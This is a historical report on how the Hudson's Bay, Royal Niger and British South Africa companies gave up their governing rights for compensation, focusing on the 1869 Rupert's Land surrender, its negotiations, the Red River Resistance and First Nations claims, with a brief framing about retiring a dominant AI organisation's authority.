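# Buying out chartered companies' right to govern, from Rupert's Land to Southern Rhodesia, and whether a dominant AI body could be retired the same way

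## Chartered companies and what it meant to buy out their right to govern

A chartered company was a company created by royal charter, with trading privileges that ordinary merchants lacked and, in the cases here, the right to govern territory. Its shareholders put up capital and hoped for dividends, as in any other company, but its officers also made laws, collected taxes such as customs duties, ran courts and police, and signed treaties. These powers were its governing rights. Between 1869 and 1923, three British companies gave up their governing rights in return for money, property or both: the Hudson's Bay Company in what is now Canada, the Royal Niger Company in what is now Nigeria, and the British South Africa Company in Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. All three stayed in business afterwards. This report calls such an exchange a compensated buyout, whether the payment is money, property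 or future income.

### Why the Crown let shareholders govern

The oldest reason for chartering companies was risk. A seventeenth-century voyage to a distant coast tied up capital for a long time with no certain return, so investors were usually rich people who could afford to wait. According to History Today's *Hudson's Bay Company*, a royal charter reduced this risk by keeping out rivals and interlopers. The Crown gained a trade and a territorial claim while private backers paid for the ships.

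By the late nineteenth century the bargain had shifted from trade towards administration. *From Defensive to Transformative Business Diplomacy* (2022), a business history of the British South Africa Company's last years in government, describes colonial powers as using these later companies to "outsource the cost of colonization". Investors carried the cost and risk of running a colony, and in exchange they could profit from whatever agreements the company reached with local rulers over land or minerals. Machingaidze, in *Company Rule and Agricultural Development*, writes that the main reason for using companies was "to finance imperialism on the cheap".

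Ministers also wanted control. The group behind the British South Africa Company could have registered an ordinary company without asking anyone, and the Colonial Secretary feared that it would then follow its own policy towards African rulers and draw Britain into military expense. The Privy Council's *In re Southern Rhodesia* (1919), a judgment on a later dispute over Rhodesian land, quotes his view that a chartered company would be "more directly subject to control". The charter was therefore partly a means of control, though a weak one. In the 1899 Commons debate on buying out the Royal Niger Company, recorded in Hansard, the Liberal leader Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman complained that government by company let the country be "insidiously led on" into new responsibilities. Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, conceded that the responsibility had rested on the government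 all along. Even if a company paid the bills, Britain was responsible for any quarrel the company's officers started with France.

### The three companies

Charles II chartered the Hudson's Bay Company on 2 May 1670. The charter (Hudson's Bay Company, 2004, Project Gutenberg) granted it Rupert's Land, the lands around all the waters inside the entrance to Hudson Strait, except those already held by another English subject or Christian ruler. The company could make laws there, try civil and criminal cases, send warships, and make peace or war with any people "that are not Christians". It could also arrest English subjects who came without its permission and send them home. In return, it owed the monarch two elks and two black beavers at each royal visit. The company's income came from furs. According to Canada's History's *The HBC Charter Comes Home*, nothing else in the project thrived for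 a century and a half, and the fur trade depended on the goodwill and expertise of Indigenous partners.

The Royal Niger Company received its charter in July 1886, under its earlier name, the National African Company. It came to the Crown with 37 treaties in which chiefs of the Niger basin had ceded territory to it, and the charter, as The London Gazette printed it, authorised the company to hold the resulting powers "for the purposes of government". Hicks Beach estimated that by 1899 its territory covered about half a million square miles and held about 30 million people. The company fought its own wars, conquering the rulers of Nupe and Ilorin and capturing the town of Bida. It made its money by trading, and had paid 6 per cent every year since the charter on a paid-up capital of £500,000. The charter allowed it to spend customs duties only on government.

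The British South Africa Company, with Cecil Rhodes among its first directors, received its charter on 29 October 1889 and came to govern both Southern and Northern Rhodesia (the latter now Zambia). The charter allowed it a police force. In 1890 it sent an expedition to occupy Mashonaland, and in 1893 it raised troops against Lobengula, the Matabele king whose mining concession was the basis of its claim to the country's minerals. Company and Crown forces drove him out after three battles against armies of between 5,000 and 8,000 men. The directors first hoped to find a goldfield to match the Rand in the Transvaal, and when they did not, they turned to selling farms to white settlers. Machingaidze writes that the company had treated the land as its own commercial asset from 1890 and disregarded African rights to it. By 1910 the shareholders had still not received a dividend.

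### Four kinds of right

A governing company might hold four kinds of rights that are easily confused. Governing rights gave it power over people. A trade monopoly let it keep competitors out. Land ownership let it sell or lease the ground. Mineral rights let the holder mine or charge others a royalty for mining, and could belong to someone who did not own the surface. A buyout could take some of these rights and leave the rest.

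The Hudson's Bay Company got all four from a single document, which made it "true and absolute Lords and Proprietors" of the territory and gave it the sole trade and the mines. The two African companies assembled their holdings piece by piece, from treaties, concessions and private purchases, and the Crown then recognised them. Neither had a legal monopoly of trade, because their charters, both printed in The London Gazette, forbade one in clause 14 (Niger) and clause 20 (British South Africa Company). Clause 20, however, did not count concessions for banks, railways, telegraphs or waterworks as monopolies.

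The ban did not fully work, because a company that governed could write rules that favoured its own trade. On the Niger the company set the price of trading licences and decided where vessels could stop for cargo or fuel. Hicks Beach thought these regulations lawful and almost unavoidable, but he admitted that they restricted everybody else's trade. Dr Clark, the member for Caithness, said that the charter had ruined merchants from Liverpool and the Clyde. A company that lost the right to govern could therefore also lose commercial advantages that its charter had never given it.

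The three settlements divided the four rights differently:

| | Hudson's Bay Company, 1869 | Royal Niger Company, 1899–1900 | British South Africa Company, 1923 (Southern Rhodesia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing rights | Gave up | Lost | Gave up |
| Trade monopoly | Gave up, but kept the right to trade | Had none in law; went on trading | Had none in law; stayed in business |
| Land | Gave up, except its posts and a claim to as much as one-twentieth of the prairie land opened to settlers | Handed over, except its trading stations and wharves | Had already lost its claim to unalienated land in 1918 |
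| Minerals | Gave up with the land it surrendered | Handed over, for half of any royalty in a defined area for 99 years | Kept |

Unalienated land was land that nobody had yet granted or sold to a private owner. It made up most of a thinly settled colony, and the British South Africa Company had counted on selling it.

### The Crown's power over the companies

All three companies held large territories, but they were still subjects of the Crown, which could make law without their consent. Parliament revised the Hudson's Bay charter as early as 1690. In Southern Rhodesia the Crown legislated by Order in Council, a form of law that the monarch makes on ministers' advice. One such order, published in The London Gazette in November 1898, capped customs duties on goods from the British Empire and set out who would control the military police.

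Ministers also had a say in daily business. Under both African charters, the Secretary of State could object to a company's dealings with a foreign power and offer a "suggestion", which the company had to follow. Both companies also had to account to him for the public revenue they raised. The government and the company could later use these accounts to calculate the administrative deficit, the amount by which a company's spending on government exceeded the taxes and duties it raised for that purpose.

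The Crown could also have its own judges rule on a company's title to land. In 1914 it asked the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, which heard appeals from the colonies, who owned the unalienated land of Southern Rhodesia. The company's directors had assumed from the outset that the company did. The judges ruled in 1918 that a chartered company conquers on behalf of the Crown, and that the Crown's advisers decide what happens to the territory. The Spectator (1918) summarized the ruling by saying that the Crown "has not parted silently" with its ownership.

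Finally, the Crown could bring a charter to an end, although the three documents made this easy to very different degrees:

- The Hudson's Bay charter ran "for ever" and contained no clause for cancelling it. Parliament had to pass an Act in 1868 to let the company surrender its rights. The drafters wrote of rights "granted or purported to be granted", as Department of Justice Canada's *Rupert's Land Act, 1868* shows, and so avoided conceding that Charles II's grant had been good in the first place.
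- The Niger charter allowed the Crown to revoke it whenever revocation seemed "expedient". The company need not have done anything wrong.
- The British South Africa Company's charter let the Crown rewrite its terms after 25 years and every ten years after that. The London Gazette gives the limits in clause 33: the power reached only "administrative and public matters", and the Crown had to pay reasonable compensation for any public buildings it took. Clause 35 allowed outright revocation if the company substantially broke the charter or failed to advance the interests for which it had asked for one.

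Governments could legally end a company's rule, but doing so was not free. The power in clause 33 did not extend to the British South Africa Company's commercial property, so a government that used it would still have faced a large private company with a claim to the minerals. The Niger charter's revocation clause did not provide for compensation, so the government could have taken the governing rights for nothing. Hicks Beach instead asked Parliament for £865,000, telling MPs that to revoke the charter without the fairest consideration would be "an act of gross injustice".

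### Surrender and revocation

In a surrender, the company returns its rights to the Crown by deed, and the Crown accepts them. The Hudson's Bay Company did this under its own seal on 19 November 1869. The company survived, and a supplemental charter of 1884 mentions the surrender before modernising the company's voting rules. The Crown can also revoke a company's rights, as it did the Royal Niger Company's, and does not need the company's consent to do so.

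The difference is large in law, since a company that must consent can refuse, but it was smaller in practice. Hicks Beach could revoke the Niger charter at will, but he had still agreed a price with the company for its steamers and buildings. Southern Rhodesia fits neither word neatly. *From Defensive to Transformative Business Diplomacy* describes the charter as revoked, but it recounts a negotiated exit in which a majority of shareholders accepted the government's offer before both sides signed in September 1923.

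### What the money was for

A payment to a departing company could rest on any of three grounds, each requiring different evidence. If the government is buying an asset, such as a barracks or a strip of river bank, it gets something it can use and can check what the same thing would cost elsewhere. If it is repaying past spending, it looks at the company's accounts. The Privy Council held in 1918 that a company that spends its own money governing on the Crown's authority is "presumptively entitled to be reimbursed". Compensation for lost future profit is the hardest to calculate, because it depends on a forecast of what the company would have earned had it stayed.

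These grounds can conflict. A company that governs at a loss has a strong claim for past spending but a weak one for future profit, since giving up government saves it money. Henry Labouchere, the Radical member for Northampton, objected in 1899 that the Niger company was keeping practically all its commercial business and shedding a heavy expense, and he could not see "why we should pay them for being relieved". Hicks Beach had already given a partial answer. He said the company had believed its tenure permanent and had therefore spent more on the territory than its trade required, and somebody else would now benefit. That is a fair argument for repaying the spending, but it does not show that the company lost any profit by ceasing to govern.

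The settlements often left the grounds for payment unclear. The deed of surrender for Rupert's Land, in Department of Justice Canada's *Rupert's Land and North-Western Territory*, states that Canada will pay £300,000 but not what for. The Niger settlement combined land, minerals and "dislocation of business" in a single sum of £150,000, so it doesn't show what the Treasury thought the lost business was worth. In Southern Rhodesia the company accepted £3.75 million instead of a larger award for past deficits, and also received a promise about its minerals.

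The cases therefore bear on when a powerful organisation will stop governing in return for payment, at what price, and how long the settlement lasts. A company that keeps land or royalties still draws an income from a country it no longer rules, and a later government may decide that the company has been paid enough. The question has come up about AI because an organisation that controlled the most advanced systems might acquire authority that others could not easily escape or replace. Governments might then want that authority back, and payment is one of the few peaceful ways to regain it that has a historical record.

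## Rupert's Land, 1863–1870: how the Hudson's Bay Company's price was settled

Investors put a price on the Hudson's Bay Company in 1863, six years before Canada agreed to buy Rupert's Land. The company later argued that its shareholders had paid a large sum relying on its charter. Canada's negotiators used the same sum to argue that the land had cost those shareholders almost nothing.

### The takeover of 1863

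In the early 1860s Edward Watkin, a British railway promoter, wanted to build a railway and a telegraph across British North America to the Pacific, on a route that crossed the Hudson's Bay Company's territory. The Duke of Newcastle, then Colonial Secretary, shared this ambition. Berens, the company's governor, was less enthusiastic and asked why such patriotic gentlemen did not simply buy the company out.

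Watkin got the money from the International Financial Society, a London investment bank founded that May. *Financializing a Junk Charter?* (Tough, 2018), a conference draft, describes the deal using E. E. Rich's history of the company and Philip Cottrell's study of the bank's records. The bank bought the company's stock, which had a face value of £500,000, for £1.5 million. This gave the old shareholders £300 for every £100 share. The bank then offered the public new stock with a face value of £2 million. Rich treated the £500,000 difference as the bank's profit, but Cottrell found that the bank was left with about £121,000 after paying Watkin, other partners and the costs of the issue, and after £200,000 went to the company as capital for a road and a telegraph.

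In the prospectus, the bank promised to open the south of the territory to European settlers. This area was the Fertile Belt, the prairie and parkland that runs from Lake Winnipeg to the Rocky Mountains, north of the American border. People who bought the new stock expected to profit more from farmland than from furs. Canadian ministers noticed the difference, and in February 1864 they referred to the recent change in the company's "constitution and objects" in a report later laid before the Legislative Council of the Province of Canada.

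The £1.5 million was the price of everything the company had, including its trading posts, goods, buildings, fur business and charter. Nobody had separately priced the land or the power to govern it. Anyone estimating the charter's value had to subtract the value of the other assets from a total, and the result depended on which total they used.

### A company that would not colonise

The new shareholders expected Rupert's Land to bring in about £5 million, according to Tough. They could raise this money by selling farms to settlers or by selling the territory to a government. They could not sell farms yet, because farmers would not come without courts, surveyed plots, registered titles and a way to get grain to market, and somebody had to pay for all of this before any land sold.

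In August 1863, within three months of the takeover, the directors resolved that officers of the Crown should take over executive and judicial authority at Red River, the main settlement, and in the south-west of the territory. The resolution set no price for giving up the company's right to govern these areas, the most important part of the country. The problem for Newcastle was that the company would keep the land, and new colonies usually paid for roads and surveys out of land sales. Sir Edmund Head, the company's next governor, told shareholders in 1866 that the Colonial Secretary would set up a Crown colony only on conditions that virtually took their land away.

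The company could still have paid for settlement itself. In 1866 the directors asked the shareholders by circular whether to begin colonising the south, and advised them against it. Holders of £1,078,840 of stock voted no and holders of £106,160 voted yes, according to company reports cited by Tough. Head had told them that taking on government offered no prospect of immediate profit. The company could not sell its land without a government, and its shareholders would not pay for one, so their best hope was to find a government that would buy.

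### Canada's plan to annex first and litigate later

The most likely buyer was Canada, which became a federal Dominion in 1867, but its ministers did not think they owed the company anything for the prairie. They argued that the charter was invalid and that, even if valid, it did not cover the Fertile Belt. The charter excluded land held by other Christian rulers, and the ministers held that the French had possessed the prairie in 1670. In their view, the French title had passed to the British Crown when France gave up Canada, so the Crown already owned the land the company wanted to be paid for.

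The Crown's own lawyers had disagreed in 1857, advising that the Crown could no longer justly question the charter's general validity and that the company's ownership of its land should be treated as valid. But they also advised that the company could not legally insist on its rights to government, taxation and exclusive trade, except so far as these followed from owning the land. If they were right, the company had a strong claim to the land but a weak one to its governing rights. That helps to explain why the negotiators spent nearly all their time on land and money.

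Canada had been reluctant to let judges settle the point. A history of Manitoba on Electric Canadian records that Canadian ministers visiting London in 1858 spoke of testing the charter in court. The Colonial Secretary approved, but in April 1859 Canada held back from doing so.

The British North America Act of 1867, which created the Dominion, seemed to offer an easier way. Section 146 allowed the Queen to admit Rupert's Land into Canada, on terms she approved, if the Canadian Parliament requested it in a formal Address. In December 1867 Parliament sent an Address asking for immediate union. It promised that, after the transfer, Canada would place any company's legal rights under the protection of "Courts of competent jurisdiction", which Canada itself would choose.

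According to a newspaper report of his speech, the Prime Minister, Sir John A. Macdonald, asked what the company's title would be worth once everyone knew that the country belonged to Canada. He thought the company would be only too glad to accept any reasonable arrangement. William McDougall, his Minister of Public Works, advised against holding up the transfer to negotiate with private parties, because American settlement was moving west and Washington openly meant to acquire more territory.

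In January 1868 Head warned the Colonial Secretary, by then the Duke of Buckingham, that a Canadian government with power over the territory could tax the company until it accepted any terms. On behalf of more than 1,700 shareholders, he asked that, before Canada took over, the British government either settle the compensation or secure the company's property in law.

Buckingham agreed that the order of events mattered. Section 146 had left the terms to the Queen's approval, and her ministers were now advised that she could not hand Canada the power to govern, consistently with the company's charter, without a further Act of Parliament. The Rupert's Land Act of July 1868 supplied the power and made it depend on a bargain. The Privy Council (UK)'s *Rupert's Land and North-Western Territory Order (UK)*, which completed the transfer in 1870, recites the steps:

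1. The company and the Queen agree on terms for surrendering the company's rights.
2. The Queen approves the terms on which Canada will receive the territory, and the Canadian Parliament puts them into an Address.
3. The Queen accepts the surrender.
4. The Queen admits the territory into Canada by Order in Council.

Because the company could refuse to surrender and Canada could refuse to pass the Address, they now had to agree on a price, even though they still disputed who owned the prairie. Canada could no longer take the country first and argue about the title in its own courts, and the company could not sell to the Crown and leave Canada with a bill it had never approved.

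### Acres, shillings and £106,431

The British government wanted the union but did not want to pay for it. In April 1868 Buckingham told the company to expect no immediate money, only some land and a share of the territorial government's later earnings from land and precious metals. The Earl of Kimberley, who had just succeeded Head as the company's governor, replied in May with a long list of demands. Buckingham made a smaller offer in December, after talks with Canada's two delegates, McDougall and Sir George-Étienne Cartier. The following March, Buckingham's successor, Lord Granville, proposed the terms that were eventually accepted.

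| | Company's demand, May 1868 | Buckingham's offer, December 1868 | Granville's terms, March 1869 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | One shilling for every acre the government disposed of, plus a quarter of its gold and silver revenue, up to £1 million in all | A quarter of land receipts and a quarter of gold and silver revenue, up to £1 million in all | £300,000 on transfer |
| Land round the posts | 6,000 acres each, outside Red River | Up to 6,000 acres each, and no more than 3,000 in the Fertile Belt | Up to 3,000 acres each outside Red River, and 50,000 in total |
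| Share of land opened to settlers | 5,000 acres for every 50,000 the government disposed of, chosen by the company | Five lots of at least 200 acres in each township | One-twentieth of the land set out in the Fertile Belt, drawn by lot |
| Taxation | None on uncultivated land | No exceptional tax, and none on wild land before survey | No exceptional tax |

Buckingham objected mainly that the company's demand would leave the new government short of money. Early land sales would have to pay for roads and surveys, and the company wanted a fixed shilling an acre however little the land fetched. It also wanted more than 500,000 acres around its posts, on sites it knew from long experience to be the best in the country, and the right to pick a tenth of all the other land. If the government granted mining land high in the Rockies, the company could claim its tenth in the richest farmland on the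 plains.

The directors thought a shilling an acre was cheap, since they had heard that prairie land in Minnesota sold for between five shillings and a pound. But Minnesota already had settlers and a government, which Rupert's Land lacked.

Kimberley's own shareholders also disliked any scheme that did not bring them a definite sum of money. He had suggested to Buckingham that £1 million in Canadian bonds might satisfy them. This was a fifth of what they had expected, but it was simple. When Sir Stafford Northcote succeeded Kimberley as governor in January 1869, he turned down Buckingham's offer and proposed again that Canada pay a single sum, in cash or bonds.

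Cartier and McDougall replied in February that £106,431 was the most the company could properly ask for the territory under any assumptions. Tough explains that they took the £1.5 million the bank had paid in 1863 and deducted the company's other assets. This implies that they valued those assets at £1,393,569. The two men were scornful of the rest of the refinancing, in which stock worth about £1.1 million had turned into £2 million "by some process which we are unable to describe".

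The subtraction was a reasonable measure of what the bank had paid for the land, but it was less fair to the people who had bought the new stock from the bank. If the calculation starts from that stock's £2 million face value and allows for the £200,000 of fresh capital, the same method leaves about £406,000 for the land. Either figure reflects only what investors had paid for the land in 1863, when it had no government, railway or market. Canada wanted the land because it intended to change that, and the delegates' method gave the company no share of the resulting increase in value.

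While the two sides argued, Canada began building a road across the disputed country. Its agent, a Mr Snow, arrived at Red River in the autumn of 1868 with orders to open a route from Fort Garry, the company's headquarters there, towards the Lake of the Woods. Locusts had destroyed the settlers' crops, and Canada paid for their labour in food. The company's local governor let the work begin, because stopping it would have meant turning away provisions in a famine. In London the company complained of trespass but said it would gladly consider a request for permission. The Canadian delegates refused to make one, answering that the company had no more right to the land than a squatter.

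By late February Granville saw little hope of a sale. He asked the directors how they meant to govern the territory if they remained responsible for it. Northcote answered that he would still prefer a Crown colony, and that the company might give up some land towards the expense or pay the whole cost itself. He thought a country with more than £400,000 of trade a year could support a government. He could not promise that the shareholders would agree, as they had voted down colonisation less than three years before.

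### Granville's terms

Granville said in February that the government could do no good by suggesting terms, but on 9 March 1869 he proposed some. Sir Frederic Rogers, his permanent under-secretary, sent them to both sides with the wry comment that a truly impartial proposal was bound to be unacceptable to both. The Privy Council (UK) order reproduces the terms in full.

Under the surrender, the company would give up its governing and property rights in Rupert's Land, along with any similar rights it had exercised elsewhere in British North America, outside Canada and British Columbia. This included the North-Western Territory, which lay beyond Rupert's Land, where the company traded and kept order but did not own the land under its charter.

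Canada would pay £300,000 in cash when it received the territory. The sum was nearly three times the delegates' valuation and less than a third of the £1 million that Kimberley had suggested. Spread over £2 million of stock, it came to £3 for each £20 share. Unlike the earlier offers, the payment was certain. Nobody knew how long land and gold revenue would take to reach £1 million, and at 5 per cent interest, £1 million paid in one sum after twenty-five years was worth about £295,000 in 1869.

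The company could keep **up to 50,000 acres around its posts**, about a tenth of what it had first claimed. The list attached to the deed of surrender includes 3,000 acres each for Edmonton House and several other posts on the Saskatchewan River, but only five acres for Deers' Lake in the northern woods. A trading post did not need 3,000 acres to buy furs, so the company was taking most of its land where it expected farms and towns.

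For fifty years the company could claim up to a twentieth of the land in any township that Canada set out for settlement in the Fertile Belt. The plots were drawn by lot, which met Buckingham's complaint that the company would take the best ground. The company had to pay its share of the survey, but Canada bore the main cost of opening the country, which would raise the value of all the plots, including the company's. The land claim therefore gave the company a share of future growth, which the delegates' valuation had left out.

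The company would lose its monopoly but remain free to trade. Canada could tax the company as it taxed others, but could not impose exceptional taxes on its land, trade or servants. Head had feared that kind of pressure.

Smaller clauses confirmed the land titles the company had already granted and required Canada to buy the company's telegraph materials at cost. The company also dropped an older claim to land in Canada. It got no mineral royalty, though it had asked for one throughout 1868 and Buckingham had been willing to grant it.

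On 12 March the directors asked for a tenth of the land instead of a twentieth, free surveys, no export duty on furs and a right to take disputes to arbitration. They also wanted Canada to take over the salary of the Anglican Bishop of Rupert's Land, which the company had contracted to pay for ever. Cartier and McDougall replied that they would recommend Granville's terms as they stood or not at all. They were especially firm about arbitration, because agreeing to it would imply that Canadian courts might not honour the bargain. Granville would add only terms that both sides had accepted.

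Even so, the parties settled some details themselves in two memoranda of 22 and 29 March. The company could claim its plots in a township up to ten years after Canada laid it out, but only from land still unsold. It would pay no more than eight cents an acre for surveying. Canada could take up to one twenty-fifth of a company block for roads and canals without paying, but had to pay for any land the company had built on or cultivated. The memorandum of 22 March also made Canada responsible for Indigenous claims to compensation for land.

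### Why the threat of a ruling worked

According to Tough, Granville threatened to send the dispute over the company's title to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council if either side refused the offer. Until then, each side had been able to treat its own view of the charter as correct, but a hearing would have ended that.

The company appeared to have less to fear from the judges than Canada did. The law officers had supported its ownership in 1857, and in 1868 Head himself had named the Judicial Committee as the right court for any inquiry. But the judges could uphold the charter and still ruin the new shareholders by finding that the French had held the prairie in 1670. The company would then be left with northern forest and none of the farmland in the prospectus.

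A legal victory might not have helped the company much either. The judges could declare that it owned the Fertile Belt, but they could not make settlers come or Canada buy. While it waited, the company would have been responsible for order at Red River, with Canadian road crews already at work and no offer pending. On 17 March, *The Times* urged the shareholders to accept, since they would probably never get such good terms again.

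A hearing on the company's title threatened Canada's case for a low price. If the judges confirmed the title, the delegates could no longer call the claim a nuisance and offer to settle it for about £100,000. They would be negotiating with the undisputed owner of the land they needed for a route to the Pacific. Canada had declined to test the title in 1859, and the delay now looked worse because of the Americans. The £300,000 price was at least a known sum, though the delegates thought it expensive and complained that the terms were much harder on Canada than its people had been led to expect.

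Both sides therefore had reason to prefer a moderate price to a ruling that might go badly wrong for them. This is an inference from what each stood to lose, and other pressures also favoured a moderate price, including the shareholders' wish for cash. Granville's threat was believable because he could carry it out without either side's consent. He had also sounded out the Canadian delegates, who were talking of going home, before he sent the terms to the company, so he knew the sale would probably go through if the company accepted.

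### From agreement to transfer

The shareholders met on 24 March to consider the terms and approved them on 9 April, on condition that Canada accept within six months. Hansard records that four days later William Monsell, the Under-Secretary for the Colonies, explained the bargain to the House of Commons in answer to a question from Charles Adderley, who had signed Buckingham's failed offer in December.

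At least one shareholder thought the company had sold too cheaply. W. H. Stewart protested to Granville in July that the directors should have held out for £500,000, half of what he said was the territory's valuation. He also complained that the chairman had taken the vote by a show of hands after members had demanded a ballot, and claimed that most shareholders opposed the sale. That claim cannot be checked without a ballot. Northcote acknowledged the protest in one sentence.

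Canada accepted in good time. Its House of Commons passed the necessary Address on 29 May 1869 and its Senate did so on 31 May. Canada planned to borrow £300,000 for the purchase, and the British government agreed to guarantee the loan, as an earlier Colonial Secretary had led Canada to expect in 1865. The British Parliament passed the loan bill on 10 August. British taxpayers paid nothing towards the price but would be liable if Canada defaulted.

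The company sealed the deed of surrender on 19 November 1869. By then people at Red River, whom nobody had consulted about the sale, were resisting the transfer, which delayed its completion until the following summer. The Queen accepted the surrender on 22 June 1870. The 1868 Act allowed only a month between acceptance and admission into Canada, and the Privy Council (UK) issued its order the next day, 23 June. Rupert's Land and the North-Western Territory became part of Canada on 15 July.

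The company had failed to get arbitration, but the order may have served it better, because under the 1867 Act the terms of such an order had the same force as a statute of the British Parliament. The company's twentieth and its protection from special taxes therefore did not depend only on Canada's good will.

The bargain also included terms that the Governor General had approved in July 1869 and that the deed and the order did not set out. The order mentions and preserves these terms but does not include them among its conditions. They gave Canada six months from the acceptance of the surrender to pay the £300,000 into the Bank of England, with interest at 5 per cent until it did so. They also increased the company's holding at Upper Fort Garry from the ten acres allowed in the March memorandum to 500, taking in the town of Winnipeg.

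## After the Rupert's Land surrender: armed resistance, Indigenous claims and ninety years of land sales

The company, Canada and the Colonial Office expected to transfer Rupert's Land on 1 December 1869. The transfer took place seven and a half months late because none of them had consulted the people who lived there. About 12,000 people lived at Red River, most of them Métis, a people descended from Indigenous women and European fur traders. They kept Canada out until it agreed to negotiate with them too.

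### The Red River Resistance

Canada sent surveyors to Red River in the summer of 1869, before it had any authority there. The Métis farmed long, narrow strips running back from the river, often without written title, and the surveyors were marking out square townships. On 11 October a group of Métis stopped a survey crew near Fort Garry. Their spokesman was Louis Riel, a 24-year-old who had studied in Montreal. Within days the Métis formed a National Committee with Riel as secretary.

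Canada had chosen William McDougall, one of the two delegates who had negotiated the purchase, to govern the territory. He travelled through the United States, and on 2 November armed Métis turned him back at the border. The same day Riel's men occupied the company's headquarters at Upper Fort Garry without a fight.

In late November Macdonald then told London that Canada would neither accept the territory nor pay the £300,000 until it could have peaceful possession. Granville objected that Canada had helped to cause the trouble, but he could not make it take over a country in revolt. The company had just sealed its deed of surrender, but it was still legally responsible for a settlement it did not control, and it had no date for payment.

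McDougall had not heard about the postponement. On 1 December he issued a proclamation in the Queen's name announcing that Canadian rule had begun, which was untrue. Macdonald had written to warn him against this, but the letter came too late. Macdonald thought that if McDougall ended the company's authority and could not put Canada's in its place, the inhabitants might lawfully form their own government to protect life and property. On 8 December Riel's supporters declared that the company had abandoned them to a foreign power without their consent, and announced a provisional government.

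Macdonald sent Donald Smith, a senior company officer, to explain Canada's intentions. Smith spoke to large open-air meetings in January 1870, after which the French-speaking and English-speaking parishes each elected twenty delegates to a convention. The convention drew up a list of rights and endorsed a provisional government with Riel as president. In March that government executed Thomas Scott, an Ontario Protestant who had taken up arms against it, and the execution caused fury in Ontario. The provisional government's delegates still went to Ottawa and negotiated with Macdonald and Cartier in April. The Canadian Parliament passed the Manitoba Act in May.

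The Act made the settlement and the surrounding country a province, with an elected legislature and seats in the federal Parliament. It allowed both English and French in the legislature and courts, protected church schools, confirmed existing landholdings, and set aside 1.4 million acres for the children of Métis families. McDougall's original commission would have given Red River an appointed governor and council.

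But the new province was small, and Canada kept control of its public land, though the older provinces controlled their own. Ottawa went on governing the rest of the territory through appointed officials. Riel did not get the written amnesty his delegates had sought, and he fled when troops arrived in August. Most of the 1.4 million acres ended up with white speculators. As the University of Saskatchewan's *Rupert's Land Transfer* explains, Canada then made treaties with First Nations but ignored Métis land rights, which led to a second resistance in 1885.

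The resistance also left the company's bargain unchanged. The assembly at Red River had demanded that this bargain never prejudice the rights of the North-West, but Section 34 of the Manitoba Act instead protected the company's rights under the surrender. The company received all the cash and land that Granville had proposed. The inhabitants had delayed the sale and won concessions from Canada, but they had no such leverage over the company, which was giving up its rule anyway.

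### Who answered for Indigenous title

First Nations had lived in Rupert's Land long before Charles II granted it to the company, which had never acquired their title. The last article of the deed of surrender, a single sentence printed by Department of Justice Canada, left Canada to dispose of any Indian claims to compensation for land that settlers needed, "in communication with the Imperial Government". The company would be "relieved of all responsibility" for those claims.

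The article covered only compensation, so it did not require Canada to obtain consent before settlement. The parties also did not estimate what the claims might cost or deduct anything for them from the company's price. The company therefore sold its interest in the land without settling the older claims to it, and could later sell the plots it had kept as freehold while Canada dealt with the claimants.

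First Nations leaders knew about the sale and objected to it. Ged Martin's *How much did Canada 'pay' First Nations for the prairies?*, a historian's attempt to price the treaties, quotes several of them. The Cree chief Wikaskokiseyin, or Sweet Grass, protested in 1871 that "no one has the right to sell" his people's lands. At Fort Qu'Appelle in 1874, during the Treaty 4 talks, the chief Paskwāw told a company official that his people wanted the £300,000. Otakaonan, another negotiator, argued that the company had no right to the land, because his people had believed they were the ones who let it in. Alexander Morris, negotiating for the Crown, replied that the lands belonged to the Queen and she could grant them to anyone she liked.

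Canada nevertheless made seven treaties between 1871 and 1877 to obtain land that, according to Morris, the Queen already owned. Its politicians changed their description of what they were buying to suit their purposes. In 1870 Macdonald told Parliament that the company had held the whole country as freehold and that there would be no "pecuniary difficulty" in meeting Indigenous claims. In 1882, while trying to keep Ontario from getting land, he told a party rally that First Nations had owned that land for centuries until his government bought it.

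The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council settled the legal question in 1888 when it ruled, in a timber dispute between Ontario and Ottawa, that the Crown had owned the land all along and that Indigenous title was "a mere burden" on that ownership. First Nations were not parties to the case, but the ruling reduced their claim to a right of use that depended on the Crown's goodwill. Granville had threatened to send the company's claim to the same court in 1869, but the company sold before the judges could test its title and kept what it was paid.

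### What the company and First Nations received

Under the treaties, Canada promised every First Nations man, woman and child a yearly payment, which was $5 by 1878, along with reserves, schools and help with farming. First Nations kept the right to hunt and fish on land that settlers had not taken up. The company had received a lump sum and land it could sell, so comparing the two settlements requires converting the yearly payments into a price.

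Martin does this with a rule of thumb from Richard Cartwright, a former Canadian finance minister, who treated a permanent yearly expense as 4 per cent interest on a debt, which makes the debt 25 times the expense. Martin applies the rule to federal spending on First Nations in Manitoba and the North-West in 1882. He leaves out the $563,000 that Canada spent on emergency food during a famine, and reduces the yearly payments and the meals that went with them to about $220,000, because that year's total included arrears. That gives a capital value of $5.5 million. Adding schools brings it to $5.65 million, and adding half the spending on farm assistance, which officials expected to taper off, brings it to $7.375 million. Counting all the farm spending would have brought it to $9.1 million.

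He then looks at what Canada was willing to pay the company for land. In 1875–76 Alexander Mackenzie's government tried to buy back the company's twentieth of the Fertile Belt, about 27,000 square kilometres, leaving it the land around its posts. The company asked for £600,000 and reluctantly accepted £550,000 in bonds, or about $2.68 million, but the Canadian cabinet had second thoughts and the deal lapsed. That price works out to roughly $99 a square kilometre, compared with about $6 a square kilometre for the 1.2 million covered by the treaties.

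The choice of multiplier can't explain so wide a gap, but the two prices were for different things. The company was selling farmland with a secure title, while the treaty area included much forest and rock. Canadian officials also regarded the treaty payments as compensation for disturbance, not as the price of freehold. Martin cautions that he knows of no other scholar who has used Cartwright's rule this way, and that anyone who uses his figure has to defend the method independently.

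*Corporate Colonialism*, an infographic from the Yellowhead Institute, a First Nations-led research centre in Toronto, adds up the money each side eventually received. It puts the company's total at $97.5 million, made up of the $1.5 million cash payment and $96 million of profit from land. It estimates that yearly payments to the signatories of the seven treaties totalled $50 million between 1871 and 2021, but warns that poor census data and confused government accounts make exact totals impossible.

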